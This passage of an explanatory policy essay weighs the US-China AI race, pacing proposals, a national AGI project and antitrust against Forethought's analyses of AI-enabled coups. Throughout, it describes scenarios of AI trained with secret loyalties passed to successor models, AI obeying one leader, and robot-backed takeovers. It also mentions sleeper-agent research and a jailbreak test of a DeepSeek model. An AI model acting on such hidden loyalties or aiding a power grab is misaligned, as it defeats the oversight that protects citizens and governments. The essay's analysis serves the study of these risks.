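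The best reply on Aschenbrenner's behalf is that sabotage threatens private companies too. If a foreign agency can ruin a training run at a secure government site, it can do so more easily at a company that Aschenbrenner thinks can barely keep its secrets. The theory also requires a state to recognise a bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. This is harder than recognising a missile launch, because AI research can speed up gradually inside data centres that also serve ordinary customers. The threat of sabotage is therefore a stronger reason to avoid openly seeking a monopoly on power than to keep the government out of security.

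### Keeping the companies and protecting the lead

Anthropic wants several private companies to keep developing AI and wants their lead over China to grow. Its May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead because the government has tightened export controls on chips and stopped the distillation of American models. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad. Anthropic also warns that a race this close could push companies to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to adopt policies that encourage caution.

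In a September essay, Amodei added that developers could use the lead to work on safety. He wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of Chinese projects, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*. He also asked the US government to stop sales of powerful chips to China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. These controls would preserve the lead that companies would use up by slowing down.

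The plan therefore depends on the size of the lead, which varies greatly with the measure. Anthropic reported in May 2026 an estimate that the best American models were "at least several months" ahead in capability. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for export controls, though seeking tighter controls gives it reasons both to overstate and to understate the lead. The gap in computing power is far wider. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American total at ten times China's and growing. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei's chips would supply 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

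On these figures, a lead of several months allows only several months of delay, not the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. For his plan to work, either the controls must first widen the lead, or Chinese progress must slow when American progress does. There is some reason to expect such a slowdown, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from. *America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that American companies could coordinate to slow frontier development without losing their lead, but calls this speculation. It also describes a scenario in which companies delay releases but continue their internal work. This would deprive Chinese developers of new models to copy, but do little to address Amodei's fear that AI is speeding up its own development inside the companies.

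A US lead over China does not let any single American company slow down. OpenAI's closest rivals are American, and it could lose customers to them through a month's delay even if every Chinese developer were two years behind. Export controls don't reduce that pressure, which is why Amodei also wants an agreement among the companies.

Widening the lead also carries risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A protected lead is less openly threatening than a national project, but anyone who believes that superintelligence would decide wars should expect China to fear both.

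### Objections to pacing

President Trump and David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised him on AI, argue that restraint at home gives China the lead. This is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, and Amodei agrees with it. In December he said he would support a full pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). The argument is much weaker against modest precautions. A country with ten times its rival's computing power can do some testing without losing its lead. And if a few months of care would be enough to lose the lead, selling China advanced chips is also dangerous.

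Other critics doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as both camps assume. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he shows it. He asks what China would lead in and for how long. He argues that a better model isn't enough to build drones, which also take minerals, factories and trained engineers. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control but assuming, in the passage on China, that the state would keep control of it.

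Anthropic's paper offers some evidence for the danger. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test using a common trick for getting round safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The paper also describes AI-assisted surveillance in Xinjiang. This evidence supports the claims about weak safeguards and repression, but it does not establish that a lead of months would let China dominate other countries militarily, and the case for a race depends most on that claim.

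Companies also have an interest in the claim that America is in an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration, telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". This self-interest is a reason to ask for evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

Nobody has yet found terms that China would accept. Its commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's plan, and Stan says Beijing called it a Cold War script. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will never sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to severely restrict trade to get a mutual agreement. Anthropic thinks talks go best when the United States is far ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert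 and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### What the race would have to be like

The race with China is a direct reason to let American companies share information about distillation and other attacks, which Anthropic asks the government to make easier. This sharing protects the American lead without slowing development. An agreement to slow down would be justified only if the United States had a lead large enough to give up some of it, and if rivalry among American companies were what stopped them from slowing down. The agreement would also need a way to end the delay if China caught up. Even then, the reason for slowing down would be safety, and the race would only limit how long the delay could last.

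Of the three policies, tolerating dominant firms is the one least justified by the race with China. It would make sense if one large company could stay further ahead of China than several competing ones, which might be so if computing power were scarce enough that dividing it held everyone back. But the United States built its present lead with several companies competing, and it already has far more computing power than China. A merger would do nothing about distillation or chip smuggling. It would also put superintelligence in the hands of a single chief executive, the outcome Aschenbrenner most wants to avoid.

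The case for a national project depends on nearly all of his premises. Superintelligence would have to be close and militarily decisive, and China would have to be so near to catching up that export controls and better company security could not stop it. The government would have to run the work more safely than the companies do, without provoking the sabotage or war that his critics predict. It would also have to prevent the project's leaders from using the project's power against their own country, a danger that Forethought thinks a single Western project would increase. If all that were true, Congress could create the project by statute, and the companies would have little need for a general exemption from antitrust law.

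## The danger of concentrated power and the case for several AI projects

Aschenbrenner fears that a chief executive in control of superintelligence could overthrow the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar share that fear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025) and extend it to presidents, generals and the head of any national project. They note that seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate. Even a dictator needs soldiers who obey, officials who carry out policy and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and soldiers have often refused to join coups. If AI could do all these jobs, a very small group could seize power without these people's help.

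Davidson and colleagues write about AI much more capable than any that existed in 2025. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and it could control robots that fully replace soldiers.

A plotter might not need to control much of an army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained such cases with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In this theory, soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so plotters mainly need to convince everyone that they have already won. Davidson thinks secret control of a tenth of a country's military AI could be enough, if the other systems did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

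### AI that obeys one person

Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make a coup easier. The first is AI that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In one scenario, a military in a stand-off with a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders, including some that could enable a coup.

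A coup could happen this way without anyone planning it from the start. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, and a head of state has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. Training AI to follow the law is the obvious safeguard, but Davidson conceded in the interview that this could lock in too much of the existing legal order. His interviewer pointed out that the American colonies broke away from Britain illegally.

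### Secret loyalties

AI could also appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. The person most likely to arrange this is an executive at a leading AI company who has replaced most of its researchers with AI. The executive could tell these systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would pass it on to its successors, until some of those successors were running military equipment.

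Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional national project much like the one Aschenbrenner expects. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development under one director, Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his staff with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, he has the AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside organisations test the systems and find nothing, because the project is so far ahead of them. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

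The evidence that this could happen is limited. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, but in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. In an auditing experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while teams that could see its training data succeeded. Audits may work if auditors get enough access. Davidson also told AXRP that a company could not be sure of escaping detection, since someone might invent a better test years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. A military would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and controlling them through one compromised model might be hard.

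### How a small lead could become a large one

The third danger is that a few people might keep the most powerful AI to themselves. This could happen if one project pulls ahead of the others, or if a few people inside a project shut out their colleagues.

Rising costs already limit how many companies can compete at the frontier, and automated research could widen the gap between them much faster. If one company fully automated its AI research four months before its closest rival, its AI systems would design better AI researchers, which would make the next improvement sooner. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months. In that case, the rival would be four months behind, but the capability gap would be about as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The leader could then widen the gap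 by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

The 40% figure came from work Davidson had not yet published, and it implies that a smaller jump is more likely than not. Some trends also favour the followers. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, and the number of groups training costly models had grown from four before 2020 to more than twenty afterwards. Davidson and colleagues think these trends are weaker overall than the forces pushing towards concentration.

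Power could become concentrated inside a single AI project even if several companies had equally capable AI. Many employees now use powerful models with few safeguards because their work requires it. As models become more dangerous, companies will probably restrict access, but a chief executive or head of state could demand an exception. Once AI does the research, few employees will have a reason to use the best models, or a chance to notice what their leaders do with them.

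In one scenario of concentrated power, a government centralises AI development for national security, and the president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools. Meanwhile, robots replace many of the country's soldiers. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks the military's AI, disables some of it and uses the rest to impose martial law.

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, though he called the number "very made up". He considers a coup about as likely as a takeover by AI itself. He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop superintelligence and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that any of them would do something as egregious as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that doing so would work. He suggested about 40% for each of two such doubtful steps, which gives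 16%, then wondered whether the total should be higher because a company and a president offer separate routes to a coup.

### One Western project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Davidson and Hadshar, is a rough research note that compares a single project with several. It came out in December 2024, six months after Aschenbrenner's essay. Davidson and Hadshar accept part of his case, namely that a single project would end the race among Western companies, could pool their computing power, and would probably have better security than any one company.

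The note finds each of these benefits smaller or less certain than it first appears:

- **Racing at home.** Regulation could also calm the race among companies. Competition can even encourage safety, because companies have reason to look for faults in rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.
- **Racing with China.** Pooled computing power might extend the American lead. But China might centralise too, or try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it as well.
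- **Theft.** One project has fewer security systems to defend and could draw on government expertise, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. Centralising might therefore keep models from lesser thieves without doing much to stop China.

The second point directly challenges Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a long lead for safety work. A government that created the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause at the crucial moment, even if it was well ahead.

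Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise to expose wrongdoing and a commercial reason to do so. The public would have less access to advanced AI, because the project would not have to compete for customers. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Aschenbrenner would rely on the state's checks and balances to control the project. Forethought replies that these checks are a matter of policy, and a project could ignore them once it was powerful enough. Companies can't just decide to stop competing, because they need to compete to survive.

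The note concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but calls the overall question very unclear. This conclusion might be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to restrain the companies, or if China could not keep up. The note also argues that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-designed central project might only train the basic models and test their safety, leaving private companies to adapt and sell them. Alternatively, regulation could pace several competing companies by requiring them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

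Davidson took a similar position in the AXRP interview. He thought a carefully designed central project could reduce the risk of a coup compared with the existing situation, in which the companies and the executive faced few constraints. He expected several regulated projects to reduce it further.

Forethought also rejects the argument that a national project is inevitable. A government can be heavily involved through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Rising training costs would reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

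Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how several governments might develop AGI together. Most of the series comes from research that Forethought does not currently plan to continue. In a podcast about the series, Forethought discussed modelling the project on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, and treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. An international project would give more governments a say, but if it replaced all other developers, everyone would still depend on one supplier.

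### The costs of having several projects

Each additional project is another group that might build an AI it cannot control, and one careless group could be enough to cause a catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams also increases the danger in most cases. Forethought hopes that regulation will contain this danger, but admits that it is hard to regulate such a new field well. Racing can increase the risk of a coup too, because a company in a hurry has less time to audit its models for hidden loyalties.

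How much these costs matter depends on how likely someone thinks AI is to escape human control. The Forethought researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone who put it at 50% could agree with everything they say about power and still prefer a single, slower project. That person might even welcome the bureaucracy that Forethought counts as a possible drawback.

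Having several projects also gives thieves more targets. Forethought's researchers think the US government could protect more than one company, or require strict security from all of them, though they say they are not experts on this.

*AI-enabled power grabs*, a short profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends sharing powerful capabilities among many parties but warns that wide distribution has its own risks, such as terrorists misusing a tool meant to keep a president in check. Davidson and colleagues account for this by proposing different access for different capabilities, so having several developers would not require any of them to release everything. Several government bodies would oversee military AI, but the public would not get it. Hacking tools would go first to people defending critical systems, and most AI for strategic advice would be widely available.

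### Concentration without a coup

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes how a small group could come to make all the important decisions without openly seizing power. Besides coups, she considers economic change and people losing the ability to understand what is happening. Governments now have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, because workers pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and AI companies supplied most government revenue.

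In her invented scenario, a company called Apex automates AI research in 2029. Fearing China, the US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. Three years later, the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another company, Paradox. The merged company would control 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict that China will overtake the United States if the merger fails. Citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of them made by the same two companies, and are told that the merger is in the national interest. The president's proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force but don't need to.

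The story shows how the separate dangers could reinforce one another, but it doesn't make any of them more probable. Hadshar says the experts she consulted disagree about which danger matters most. She also lists reasons why power might not become concentrated: AI progress might not accelerate uncontrollably, strong competition might keep good AI widely distributed, and AI might help citizens monitor their governments.

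### Would enforcing antitrust law help?

In Hadshar's scenario, blocking the merger might have preserved a rival with its own AI and its own view of the facts. This suggests that people who fear concentrated power should favour strict antitrust enforcement, but Forethought's two studies mention antitrust only briefly. The note on a single Western project lists legal pressure against monopolies as one reason why centralisation isn't inevitable. *AI-Enabled Coups* says in a footnote that the authorities could use antitrust law to break up an AI monopoly, but probably not in time. Lawsuits often take years, a monopoly is not in itself illegal in the United States, and a chief executive could hide assets in subsidiaries or companies that allies own.

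In one of the report's scenarios, such an attempt fails. A company automates its research and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build thousands of small drones and uses them to take over the capital. The government needed to act before the company could resist, when the company might not yet have looked like a monopolist.

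A deeper difficulty is that antitrust law deals with market power, the ability to charge too much or offer too little because customers lack alternatives. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI companies will probably not have much market power. Training the best model is expensive, but matching it six months later costs far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a model that far outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Goldstein and Salib, who both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, also warn that some antimonopoly rules could discourage innovation, which would raise prices and reduce quality in the long run.

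They say their argument supports few conclusions about other kinds of power. In one future they sketch for 2045, four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and have automated about 6% of the world economy, yet competition keeps their profit margins near 1%. An antitrust authority might find nothing wrong, even though the companies would be immensely powerful. A six-month delay that does customers little harm could also be decisive during the kind of rapid acceleration Davidson describes. And companies might never sell the most dangerous capabilities, keeping them for internal use instead.

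Most of the remedies in *AI-Enabled Coups* have little to do with market competition:

| Danger | Main remedies in the report | What antitrust enforcement could add |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys one leader | Train AI to follow the law; divide control of military AI among several officials | Little |
| AI has a secret loyalty | Audit models and training data; use several projects' AI to develop military systems | Keep independent suppliers in existence |
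| One project pulls far ahead | Avoid centralising; share capabilities with trusted outsiders | Block mergers between leading developers |
| A few people control a project's best AI | Monitor its use; give employees, auditors and legislators access | Little |

Antitrust enforcement is most useful for preventing the last independent rivals from merging. Davidson told AXRP that even two separate companies would provide much of the protection. Each company's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties, and a military could use one company's system to control a robot and give the other's the power to shut it down. By this reasoning, going from two leading developers to one is far more dangerous than going from six to five. Competition among weapons manufacturers would not replace competition among AI developers, because the manufacturers might all use the same company's AI to design their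 products.

Checks of this kind would also require rivals to cooperate. To look for secret loyalties, auditors need access to training data and a model's inner workings, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Companies could give that access to an independent auditor with little antitrust risk, but direct checks between competitors might need a narrow safe harbour. Someone who fears concentrated power can therefore support both strict merger control and some antitrust relief for safety cooperation.

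The danger of concentrated power also affects what an agreement to slow down should contain. If the leading companies delayed only their public releases, their executives would keep using increasingly powerful models while everyone else waited, which would widen the gap in access that Davidson and colleagues fear. A joint slowdown would be safer if it covered internal development and let outsiders see which models the companies were using and for what.
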